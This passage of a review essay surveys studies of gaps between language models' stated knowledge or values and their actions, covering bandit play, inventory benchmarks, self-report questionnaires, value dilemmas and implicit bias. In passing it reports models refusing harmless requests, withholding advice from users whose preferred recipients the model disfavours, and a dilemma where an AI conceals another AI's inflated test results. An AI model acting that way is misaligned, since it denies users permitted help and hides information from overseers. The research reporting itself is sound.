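Taken literally, the formula means that a single mistake anywhere is enough for potemkin understanding. But people who can define a sonnet also make careless mistakes with sonnets, and we still assume they know what a sonnet is. A model that misapplies a concept might also have made an ordinary slip.

Mancoridis and colleagues give several reasons to think these failures are more than slips. In one test, they simulated keystone sets that required some correct classifications as well as the definition, and models that passed did only modestly better on ten further questions. This shows that a few more exam questions aren't enough to certify a model, but it doesn't rule out slips. If a model slipped at random on a quarter of all questions, passing the early ones wouldn't make it any more likely to answer the later ones correctly.

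A test of self-consistency gives better evidence. Nine models wrote examples and non-examples of each concept, then judged their own work in a separate request. GPT-4o scored 0.64 on the doubled scale, meaning its judgements contradicted its earlier answers about 32% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 overall and did no better than guessing on game theory. These contradictions are too frequent to be explained by occasional mistakes.

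In a related test, the models wrote new questions about a topic, answered them and graded the answers. Claude had correctly defined second cousins as people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents. It then wrote a question about two people, where the grandfather of one person's father and the grandfather of the other person's mother were brothers. It answered "third cousins", which is correct because the nearest ancestors the two people share are the brothers' parents, who are their great-great-grandparents. But Claude then graded this answer as wrong.

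The researchers also show errors that they believe no person who understood the concept would make, but they selected these examples and did not test people on the same tasks. Some tasks were hard. One was to construct a game whose equilibrium has a player choose the first action with a specified probability, and a student who can define the equilibrium might well fail at this on the first attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task in game theory but only 18% of those on psychological biases.

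DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 for self-disagreement, meaning it almost always agreed with its own examples, but its failure rates on the three tasks in the first table were 0.47, 0.39 and 0.52. A correct definition failed to predict correct use in both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, but the reasons seem to differ. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have a consistent misunderstanding or lack a skill, whereas GPT-4o seems to apply two conflicting standards.

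### A rule that ends by naming the action

Writing verse takes skill beyond knowing a definition. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) instead used a task in which the rule determines the action. In a multi-armed bandit, a player faces several buttons, and each gives a random reward that varies around its own fixed average. The player doesn't know the averages and has 50 presses to earn as much as possible, so each press is a choice between trying a new button and using the best one found so far.

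The upper-confidence-bound algorithm settles this by giving each button a score and pressing the button with the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the player learns more about the button. The researchers told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write down the algorithm, compute the scores and act on them.

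In their example, the model had pressed two buttons 11 times in all.

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 + 1.09 = 1.58 |
| Green | 7 | 0.79 | 0.79 + 0.83 = 1.62 |
| Any other | 0 | none | infinite |

A button with no presses has an infinite score because n is zero, so the algorithm requires the player to try one of those. Gemma got some of the arithmetic wrong but correctly wrote infinity for the untried buttons. It then wrote that it would explore them later and that green had the highest score, and it pressed green.

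Over 64 games, the model gave the highest score to the right button in 87% of its calculations. Even after a correct calculation, it chose the optimal action only 21% of the time. It chose the "greedy" action, the button with the highest score among those it had already tried, 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction).

The failure is narrower than these figures suggest. The researchers counted an action as greedy only if it wasn't also optimal. Once a player has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is the best overall, so a greedy error can occur only while some button is untried. A model that keeps putting off exploration can repeat the same mistake on dozens of presses. In those cases, "knowing" may mean little more than writing an infinity sign as an untried button's score. The error in the example occurs within the written reasoning, where Gemma names green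 as the highest-scoring button a few lines after giving other buttons infinite scores.

Gemma2 27B nearly matched the algorithm when software made it try every button at the start. It could use information about the buttons well enough but did not gather it on its own.

Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma2 by reinforcement learning, rewarding reasoning that led to higher payoffs. Both versions then came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The share of buttons the smaller version tried had risen by 12 percentage points after 30,000 updates, although it had explored less partway through. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. The training clearly improved play, but the paper doesn't report a comparison of the trained models' calculations with their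 actions, so it is less certain how far the training made them follow a rule they had stated.

### A reference policy with the same information

In longer tasks, you can't tell from a poor result whether an agent misjudged the situation or judged it correctly and acted badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to separate these two failures. The agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions affect its costs: demand, supplier health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. The agent sees only symptoms, such as how long ships wait for a berth. Each week it places an order and has to write down its reasons.

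Some earlier benchmarks compared agents with a policy that could see hidden information, so an agent's shortfall mixed ignorance with bad decisions. The reference policy in STOCKTAKE gets the same weekly observations as the agent. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the action that costs least across them. A second, much simpler policy ignores the symptoms and always orders up to a fixed stock level. The agent's skill is

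skill = (simple policy's cost − agent's cost) / (simple policy's cost − reference policy's cost)

In one run, the simple policy cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. The model therefore saved $562 of the $2,169 that paying attention to the symptoms was worth, which gives it a skill of 0.26.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Mean skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
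| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models usually named a problem within a week of its start, but two of them still did worse on average than a policy that makes no diagnosis.

The models made opposite kinds of mistake. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that a port was congested but still counted 104 units in transit as supply, although many of them were stuck behind the congestion. With its shelves empty, it wrote that "ordering more now would only add to an already oversized pipeline". DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by locking in freight rates for four weeks, paying for air freight and ordering 80 more units. It already had 117 on the way, and customers were buying about 20 a week.

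The models act poorly after a correct diagnosis, but a diagnosis such as "the port is congested" doesn't specify what to order. Deb and Krishnan disclose that the reference policy also uses the true probabilities behind the simulation, such as how long congestion tends to last, while the models get only a description in words. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from having less information about how the simulated world works. The detection rates are also generous because they don't penalise false alarms.

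Another of the benchmark's measures, how often models ran out of stock in weeks when they had correctly named a problem, is harder to interpret. In runs with long disruptions, the rate was 34 to 43%. But across all runs, every model ran out more often in the problem weeks it diagnosed than in those it missed (34% against 19% for Claude Sonnet 5), probably because severe problems are easier to notice and also more likely to cause a shortage.

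### When the facts settle the decision

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 17 fast systems that pick an action from a list without writing any reasoning, and used GPT-6.1, a reasoning model, for comparison. For each of 19,663 situations from games, customer service and other tasks, they asked what to do next and, separately, factual questions about the situation, such as what the agent was carrying and whether its last action had worked. In the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

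That range makes the problem look worse than it is. GPT-6.1 got all the facts right in 94% of situations, so most of its errors would follow correct reading even if reading made no difference to its choices. In fact, it chose wrongly less often after reading correctly (10.5%) than after a mistake in reading (29.9%). Some of the actions marked wrong were also fine. In a cooking game, 96% of those GPT-6.1 took after reading correctly were as good as the listed answer.

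The factual questions may also leave out something the decision depends on. If an agent has to put a cup in the sink in one situation and on a shelf in another, knowing that it holds a cup isn't enough. Li and colleagues turned this into a test. If G(s) is the set of right actions in situation s, the answers are sufficient for a group of situations that share them only if

∩ G(s) ≠ ∅

which means that at least one action is right in every situation in the group.

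They then wrote 1,200 situations that pass this test. Each has a record of events and four numbered rules, and the system has to apply the first rule whose condition holds, or take a default action if none does. The next table shows how often four systems chose correctly when given the record, the record plus their own earlier answers about the facts, or only a list of the facts.

| System | Record | Record and own answers | Facts alone |
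|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| SimpleJev-27B | 55.1% | 82.7% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 | 92.8% | 93.1% | 100% |

JEV, a commercial system from TypeSafe AI, could find facts and apply rules separately, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. In 125 of its 251 errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one. In another 103, it acted on a true fact that none of the rules mentioned. When ordinary code applied the rules to JEV's answers, 99.6% of the decisions were correct. This closely resembles the result for GPT-4o, whose descriptions of probabilities were accurate enough for software to sample from.

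Outside these constructed cases, models often lacked a plan. In a household game, giving JEV a list of the relevant facts improved its decisions by 5.3 percentage points, while telling it the next sub-goal improved them by 16.3. JEV could name that sub-goal itself in only two-thirds of situations.

In customer-service tasks, researchers changed one field in a customer's record so that the company's policy required a different action. Several systems answered every question about the changed record correctly, but Clef switched to the new action in only 22% of cases and Qwen3.8-27B in 57%.

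### Information that a model doesn't report

A model can also have more information than it states. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used probes, simple statistical models trained on a network's internal activity, to estimate hidden facts in games, such as an opponent's card. The probes were more accurate than the language model's own answers in four of five comparisons. Acting optimally on the probes' estimates would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games.

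A probe shows that information is present in the network but not that the model uses it to choose, so this may not be a failure to act on beliefs. In the repeated games, the prompt also required a one-letter answer with no reasoning, and a preference for particular letters accounted for part of the poor play.

### One gap or several

These failures probably have different causes, because no single kind of help works in most cases. In the tests with numbered rules, deleting the irrelevant facts raised Clef's accuracy by 33 percentage points, to 92.4%, but JEV's by only 7.8 points. JEV needed the relevant facts in one place. Gemma2 needed something to make it try new buttons, and in the household game JEV needed a plan.

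The term "knowing-doing gap" fits best when a model has already stated everything that determines the action. This is true of JEV's errors with the numbered rules, the customer-service cases and Gemma2's infinite scores. The term fits less well for most of the shortfall in STOCKTAKE, because a model that has made the correct diagnosis still has to solve a hard planning problem. It also fits less well for many of the potemkin cases, because knowing what a haiku is and writing one under extra conditions are different skills.

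### What explicit reasoning removes

Written reasoning should help most when a model has the facts but doesn't combine them, because it gathers those facts in one place. JEV's improvement when it saw its own answers supports this, as do GPT-6.1's 86 errors on the same tests. GPT-6.1 had answered all four relevant questions correctly in only 26 of those cases, so it had usually misread something rather than failed to combine the facts. But this is a comparison between different models, and Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 99.1% of the time without written reasoning, so reasoning isn't the only way to succeed.

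In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) compare models within the same family. They gave models 1,076 tasks, only some of which required outside tools such as a weather service. In one condition, a model only had to name the tools it would need. In the other, it did the task and could call any tools. Their "directional gap" is the percentage of tasks in which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the percentage in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly.

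On tasks that required tools, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B had a gap of 42.58 points (43.87 − 1.29), while the reasoning version had a gap of 1.96 (4.31 − 2.35). Results on tasks that needed no tools suggest that the reasoning version's gap was smaller for some reason other than reasoning helping the model act on what it knew. The table shows how closely the tools each version named or used matched the ones required.

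| Qwen3-235B | Tools needed: judgement | Tools needed: action | No tools needed: judgement | No tools needed: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 98.7% | 57.3% | 8.0% | 45.5% |
| Reasoning version | 97.7% | 97.2% | 24.6% | 18.9% |

The ordinary version answered that tools were necessary for almost every task, so its 98.7% reflects little ability to distinguish tasks that need tools from those that don't. The reasoning version called tools far more often, both when they were needed and when they weren't. At least part of the fall from 42.58 to 1.96 therefore seems to come from a general increase in tool use.

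Reasoning didn't reliably help other models either. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a gap of 44.51 on tasks that required tools. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised more often that it needed no tool, but the share of no-tool tasks in which it recognised this and still called one rose from 23% to 42%.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues measured what happens as a model reasons. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid. Probes estimated where the model "believed" it was, and a second statistical model inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the expected value that the chosen move gives up:

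gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The probes' estimates of the model's location became less precise after reasoning, so a more precise representation of the grid doesn't explain the improvement. The measure is unreliable, though, because the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while guessing among four directions would get 25% right. Some of the fall in the gap could reflect a better fit. Even after reasoning, the model sometimes walked into a wall in a direction it correctly reported as blocked.

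Okcu and colleagues also stopped the model's reasoning partway, added a sentence asserting that its second-choice move was correct, and made it answer at once. The model switched to that move at least 90% of the time, except when it had been more than 95% sure of its first choice, where it switched 62.5% of the time. Reasoning can therefore strongly influence what a model does, even when the conclusion is wrong. Gemma2's written reasoning about the buttons ended with the wrong conclusion that green had the highest score, and the model pressed green.

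## Stated values and traits compared with conduct

Values and traits specify conduct less precisely than a rule such as "press the button with the highest score" does. If a model describes itself as cautious, it isn't clear which requests it should refuse, and a model that ranks honesty above loyalty might still reasonably overlook a colleague's small exaggeration. Conduct that seems to contradict a stated value is therefore harder to interpret than a broken rule.

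Psychologists met the same problem in people. In 1969, Allan Wicker reviewed the research and concluded that attitudes probably don't predict behaviour. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, described both attitudes and acts by four elements: target, action, context and time. They found that attitudes predicted acts well only when the two matched closely in at least the target and the action. On this view, someone's attitude to recycling bottles is a better guide to whether they will recycle bottles than their concern for the environment is.

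*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with a particular behaviour at more than about 0.20, while the intention to perform a specific act typically correlates with the act at about 0.47. So when a model's self-report does not predict its conduct, the self-report may be meaningless, or the researchers may have compared a general statement with a particular act.

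### What the studies correlate

A typical study gets a model's stated values or traits from a questionnaire, a set of ratings or a ranking. It gets the conduct from scenarios, tasks or ordinary requests, and then correlates the two. A correlation runs from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfect agreement). Pearson's r compares scores, and Spearman's ρ compares ranks. For n items without ties,

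ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d<sup>2</sup> / (n(n<sup>2</sup> − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks.

Some studies compare models with each other, testing whether those that call themselves most cautious also act most cautiously. Others test whether a single model favours the same charities when it states its preferences and when it gives advice, for example. The two methods can give different results because, if every model favoured the same charities, each model's statements could predict its own advice perfectly but couldn't be used to predict differences between models.

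A correlation also doesn't measure how far self-reports are from conduct on average. If every model overstated its caution by the same amount, the two would still correlate perfectly. Some researchers therefore also report the average gap in percentage points.

### Traits written for language models

Most early studies gave models human personality tests, usually of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Those tests might fail just because models don't differ from one another in the ways people do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) avoided this problem by using 300 new items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation,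 and a statistical analysis grouped the answers into five traits.

To measure conduct, Contreras sent every model 20 ordinary requests, five times each. Three AI judges rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The table shows the correlations across models.

| Trait | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and AI judges | People's ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
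| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses doubtful requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The people and the AI judges agreed fairly well, so the models did differ in ways that a good self-report could have predicted, but the models' actual self-reports hardly did. Guardedness is the clearest case because people rated it more reliably than any other trait. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it far more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the other models, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

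Noisy ratings weaken any correlation, but one can correct for this:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

For guardedness, this gives −0.14 / √(0.94 × 0.62), or about −0.18, so noise does not explain the lack of a positive relationship. With only 25 models, the 95% interval for guardedness is wide, from −0.49 to 0.16, and is compatible with no relationship. The interval for verbosity, the apparent exception, also includes zero, and models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably longer replies (r = 0.12).

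The self-reports also disagreed with one another. For some items, the models rated how well a description fitted them, and for others they chose among four responses to a scenario. When both types of item covered the same tendency, their rankings of the models were unrelated, with a mean correlation of −0.07. Answers to the descriptive items were very consistent, so the questionnaire measured something stable, but that may have been little more than a habitual way of filling in questionnaires.

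Self-reported responsiveness agreed fairly well with AI ratings (0.53) but barely with human ratings of the same models (0.18). Developers who use one model to grade another could therefore overestimate how useful these self-reports are. The difference is only just statistically significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

At 0.09, these results are not far below what one would expect from people, whose traits seldom exceed 0.20. The items describe general tendencies, so a fairer test would match each statement to a situation.

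### Statements turned into situations

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (February 2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues took items from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them as statements about giving advice. For example, an item about putting oneself in the other person's shoes when upset became a statement that the model recommends doing so. They turned 155 such statements into 2,262 dilemmas, each with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every dilemma.

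The researchers asked 25 models for advice on each dilemma 20 times and told them to recommend a single action. They compared this advice with the models' self-reports only on dilemmas where fewer than seven of ten human respondents agreed. Leaving out the clear-cut dilemmas keeps sensible exceptions from looking like inconsistency. For example, a model that usually recommends seeing the other person's side might make an exception when that person is plainly in the wrong.

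All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of the impulsiveness scale, yet most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time on average. These results are hard to compare directly because a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't specify how often a model will give impulsive advice, and that rate depends partly on how attractive the dilemmas make the impulsive option. The models also tended to settle on one answer, as they do when asked for random numbers. Even when people split evenly, a model's 20 replies agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. A slight leaning towards impulsive advice could therefore produce a very high rate.

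These objections apply less to how the models rank against one another, but self-reports often failed to predict that too. Models that claimed more of a trait did not reliably show more of it. Each dilemma was based on the statement it tested, so a mismatch between general statements and particular acts is a less likely explanation for the failure.

In *Your LLM, Your Style* (August 2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues measured the gap between questionnaire answers and choices in older open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. They wrote 3,200 situations covering 20 patterns of behaviour, such as financial risk-taking and obedience, and gave each situation two sensible options. They then compared each model's questionnaire score, converted to a percentage, with how often it chose the matching option. The gap averaged 22.7 percentage points and was at least 40 points in a fifth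 of the comparisons.

The gap was largest, at 47.5 points, for acting rashly when upset. On this trait, the models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in the situations, whereas the models in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study described themselves as less impulsive than their advice was. The two studies used different models and questions, but together they are evidence against the idea that models simply flatter themselves.

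Liu and colleagues also compared four settings, in which the model chose for itself, advised someone on an everyday matter, recommended a way to do a task, or did the task. For a given model and pattern of behaviour, the highest and lowest rates across these settings differed by 23.4 points on average. Two halves of the test within one setting gave almost the same profile (a correlation of 0.93), so the differences between settings weren't noise. Profiles correlated at 0.89 between the two advice settings, but only at 0.63 between first-person choices and tasks.

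Some of the 22.7-point gap arises because Liu and colleagues averaged conduct across the four settings before comparing it with the questionnaire answers. An answer that was accurate for one setting could still differ from that average.

### Intentions about a particular task

Kocielnik and colleagues tested Ajzen and Fishbein's rule more directly, by varying how specific the questions were. They gave 11 models four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, a conformity test of sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions), a test of whether the models state their confidence honestly, and a word-sorting test of implicit bias.

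Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire and a set of questions based on Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which covers attitudes, social pressure, sense of control and intentions concerning one specific act. The second set included a question about whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game, whereas a broad questionnaire might include one about whether it is cautious in general.

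The researchers repeated this under 54 conditions per model, varying settings such as the temperature and the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation). A positive correlation means, for example, that a model behaved more cautiously in the conditions where it had reported more cautious intentions. The table gives the results for the specific questions.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
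|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average for the first three tasks was 0.40, which is within the usual range for people. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 or 0.07 on the same tasks. This is good evidence that specific questions predict behaviour better. Including the implicit bias task lowers the average to 0.25, but Kocielnik and colleagues exclude that task because the theory applies only to deliberate acts.

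The separate conversations are a better guide to ordinary use, since customers won't begin with a questionnaire. In those conversations, the results for honesty largely held, but the link between intention and sycophancy disappeared.

To find out why, the researchers compared each model's answers and conduct between the two arrangements. The answers about sycophancy stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.59, but conduct in one arrangement was almost uncorrelated with conduct in the other (−0.02). In some models the pattern of conduct reversed, with correlations of −0.96 for Qwen 235B, −0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −0.89 for DeepSeek V3.1. After answering the questions, these models gave in most in the conditions where they gave in least without them.

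Asking a model to consider a behaviour apparently works as a mild instruction to perform it. The questionnaire therefore caused much of the agreement between stated and actual sycophancy within a conversation. Across separate conversations, any agreement has to come from something stable in the model or its settings.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation across separate conversations (0.65 and 0.66). Qwen 235B's correlation dropped from 0.72 within one conversation to −0.14 across separate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlation was negative even within one conversation, at −0.53.

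Giving the models characters to play, using 30 different descriptions, made their self-reports more consistent between conversations in three-quarters of the combinations of model and task. But it didn't restore the link between self-reports and conduct in any model that had lost it, and on honesty the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A company that gives its assistant a personality may therefore make the assistant's self-description more consistent without making its conduct match that description.

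### Preferences that carry over into advice

Some statements do predict a model's conduct in a separate conversation. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, asked five leading models which recipient they preferred in every pairing of 72 possible donation recipients. The study turned the 2,556 comparisons into a ranking with the Elo system, which rates chess players by their wins and losses. The models also ranked 36 of the recipients directly, and these rankings correlated with the Elo rankings at 0.91 to 0.92.

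The researchers then asked the models, in new conversations, which of two recipients a user should donate to. The advice correlated almost perfectly with the models' stated preferences (0.94 to 0.98). When a model had to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These are far higher than anything in the trait studies, but the statement and the act are also unusually similar. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" concern the same recipients and require nearly the same judgement. The donation request also described the choice as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

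Refusals are a stronger test, because nobody asked the models to treat some recipients differently. Without special prompting, the models often declined to give advice, and the researchers kept asking until they got an answer. All five models refused more often when the choice involved recipients they preferred less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. A user who supports one of those recipients would get less help and have no way of knowing why.

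The preferences had much less influence on how well the models worked. In one test, the models answered reading questions for a user who would donate the prize money to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient. In one of them, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Another model showed the opposite pattern on one of the two question sets, and the remaining two models showed no relationship. On longer tasks that required tools or hacking skills, the preferences had no detectable effect in any model. This test covered only ten recipients per model, so it could have missed a small effect.

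*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found a similar division in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models chose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries or policies. A ranking fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4% of the rest. The preferences were therefore highly consistent, but they didn't act as incentives to produce better work.

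However, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models persisted for different lengths of time in a task leading to a donation, depending on who would receive it. The findings may be compatible, because how long to keep trying is a choice, while accuracy depends largely on ability. Slama and colleagues also suggest that training models to be helpful may create a strong pressure to do well regardless of who benefits.

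### Values in dilemmas

A ranking of abstract values is very far removed from any particular act. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes 16 values from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI have published about how their models should behave, and sets them against one another in dilemmas called AIRiskDilemmas. In one, an AI system learns that another AI has been exaggerating its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Reporting the deception counts as a win for truthfulness, and hiding it as a win for protection. The wins and losses across 3,000 dilemmas are used to rank the model's "revealed" values.

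The researchers also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which value in every possible pair mattered more. The correlation (ρ) between stated and revealed rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas. That 13-place difference alone lowers ρ by 6 × 13² / 4,080, or about 0.25.

These negative correlations are what one would expect if the stated rankings were unrelated to the revealed ones, so they don't show that the models do the opposite of what they profess. With only 16 values, two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as Claude's nearly a quarter of the time.

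Chiu and colleagues found that the values 28 models revealed in the dilemmas correlated with their scores on HarmBench, a test of whether models resist requests for harmful help. Models that gave more weight to privacy (0.51), truthfulness (0.43) and respect (0.40) tended to be safer, and those that gave more weight to care (−0.48), learning (−0.49) and sustainability (−0.55) tended to be less safe. Six of the 16 values reached significance, compared with about one expected by chance. However, many of the models come from the same few families, so they aren't 28 independent cases.

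The result for care is a reason not to read too much into a value's name. In the dilemmas, actions that expressed care were also 1.69 times as likely as other actions to involve deception, perhaps because protecting someone can mean hiding an unwelcome truth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled each action with both its values and its risky behaviours, so the model's own associations may account for some of that figure, a problem HarmBench does not have.

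It is unclear whether stated values would have predicted the HarmBench scores equally well, because Chiu and colleagues collected stated values from only two models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support for relying on choices instead. In three social dilemmas, models without an assigned persona played more for their own payoff than their answers to direct questions implied, but preferences and decision habits inferred from one game helped predict choices in another.

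### Letting a model answer "it depends"

Chiu and colleagues' direct questions allowed only two answers, so a model with no real preference between creativity and learning still had to pick one. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and also let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

When the direct questions allowed these neutral answers but the dilemmas still forced a choice, the correlations generally rose sharply, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. The models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the direct questions, and the researchers ranked the values using only the remaining answers. Those answers presumably reflect the model's firmer preferences, which better predict its choices. More capable models also tended to have higher correlations under this format.

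When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlations fell to around zero or below for many models. This reflects a weakness of the measure more than inconsistency in the models. A model that answers "Depends" to both the direct question and the dilemma is consistent, but those answers give the researchers nothing to rank, and too few other choices remain for a reliable correlation.

The same models can therefore appear consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers a researcher allows. The near-zero results from forced questions probably understate how well the models' firm preferences predict their conduct. The higher figures apply only to comparisons where the models stated a preference without being forced to.

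Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into its system prompt before the dilemmas. A few small models became slightly more consistent, but many models, including the Claude models, became less consistent. In the sycophancy results, by contrast, a few questions in the conversation about one specific behaviour were enough to change conduct. A list of 16 abstract values may be too general to guide a choice between two actions.

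The values a model expresses also vary with the length of its answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared five small open models' brief decisions on everyday dilemmas with longer replies, in which each model had to present 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values it preferred most. The values in the short and long answers correlated only weakly, and training the models to follow human preferences improved the agreement modestly. The values also differed between long answers with different numbers of arguments, so it would be hard to choose one format as the true measure of what a model values.

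### Rejecting stereotypes and repeating them

On bias, the stated value is clear and nearly every developer trains for it. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that GPT-4 does well on standard bias tests. When a question gave too little information to choose between people from different social groups, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. Earlier research had found that it overwhelmingly rejects statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

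The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair social groups with good or bad words. Since a model's reaction time is meaningless for this purpose, they gave each model a list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels next to each word. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones. Across eight models, they found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

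Some of the 16-out-of-16 result may reflect how English uses the words "black" and "white", since the colours have long symbolised bad and good. The bias was smaller when the test used names of African origin instead, and there was none with Asian and Hispanic names.

The decision tests are harder to dismiss. In one, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. In another, it tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the black candidate for a secretarial one. Across all the models, bias was weaker in the decisions than in the word associations, but it was still present for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

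As with the number 42, no single suggestion of this kind breaks the norm, so asking a model whether it agrees with a prejudiced statement will not reveal the fault. The models also tend to settle on one answer, which may exaggerate a mild association, though Bai and colleagues did not test this.

Schwitzgebel's Juliet, who sincerely argues for racial equality but grades with a bias, is a close human parallel. A stated intention may even predict the opposite behaviour. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, models sorted words more stereotypically in conditions where they reported a stronger intention to be unbiased, whether or not they were asked about their intentions in the same conversation as the task.

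Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligned but Blind* that alignment training increases implicit bias by making models less aware of race. If a model doesn't represent "black" as referring to race in a given sentence, nothing prompts it to apply what it has learned about avoiding racial stereotypes. If this is right, the training that teaches a model to reject prejudice when asked about it also makes the model less likely to detect prejudice in its own answers.

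## Whether models can predict their own behaviour

In the studies of stated values, answers matched conduct best when the question asked about one particular act. A prediction is even more specific, because it is about what the model will do in a given situation, or how often. Anyone can check it by putting the model in that situation.

An accurate prediction alone doesn't show that a model knows anything about itself. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) gave four models 300 requests on sensitive topics, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, with two paraphrases of each. The models predicted whether they would refuse, then answered the same requests in a fresh context. Their accuracy ranged from 80.0% (Llama 3.1 405B) to 95.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). But most people who have used a chatbot could predict many of these refusals too. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell to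 about 78% on requests that it refused only some of the time.

Gondil didn't ask anyone else to predict the same refusals. A better test compares the model's predictions with those of an outside observer who has the same data on the model's behaviour. If the model's predictions are still more accurate, it has privileged access, meaning information about itself that the observer lacks.

### Training a model to predict itself

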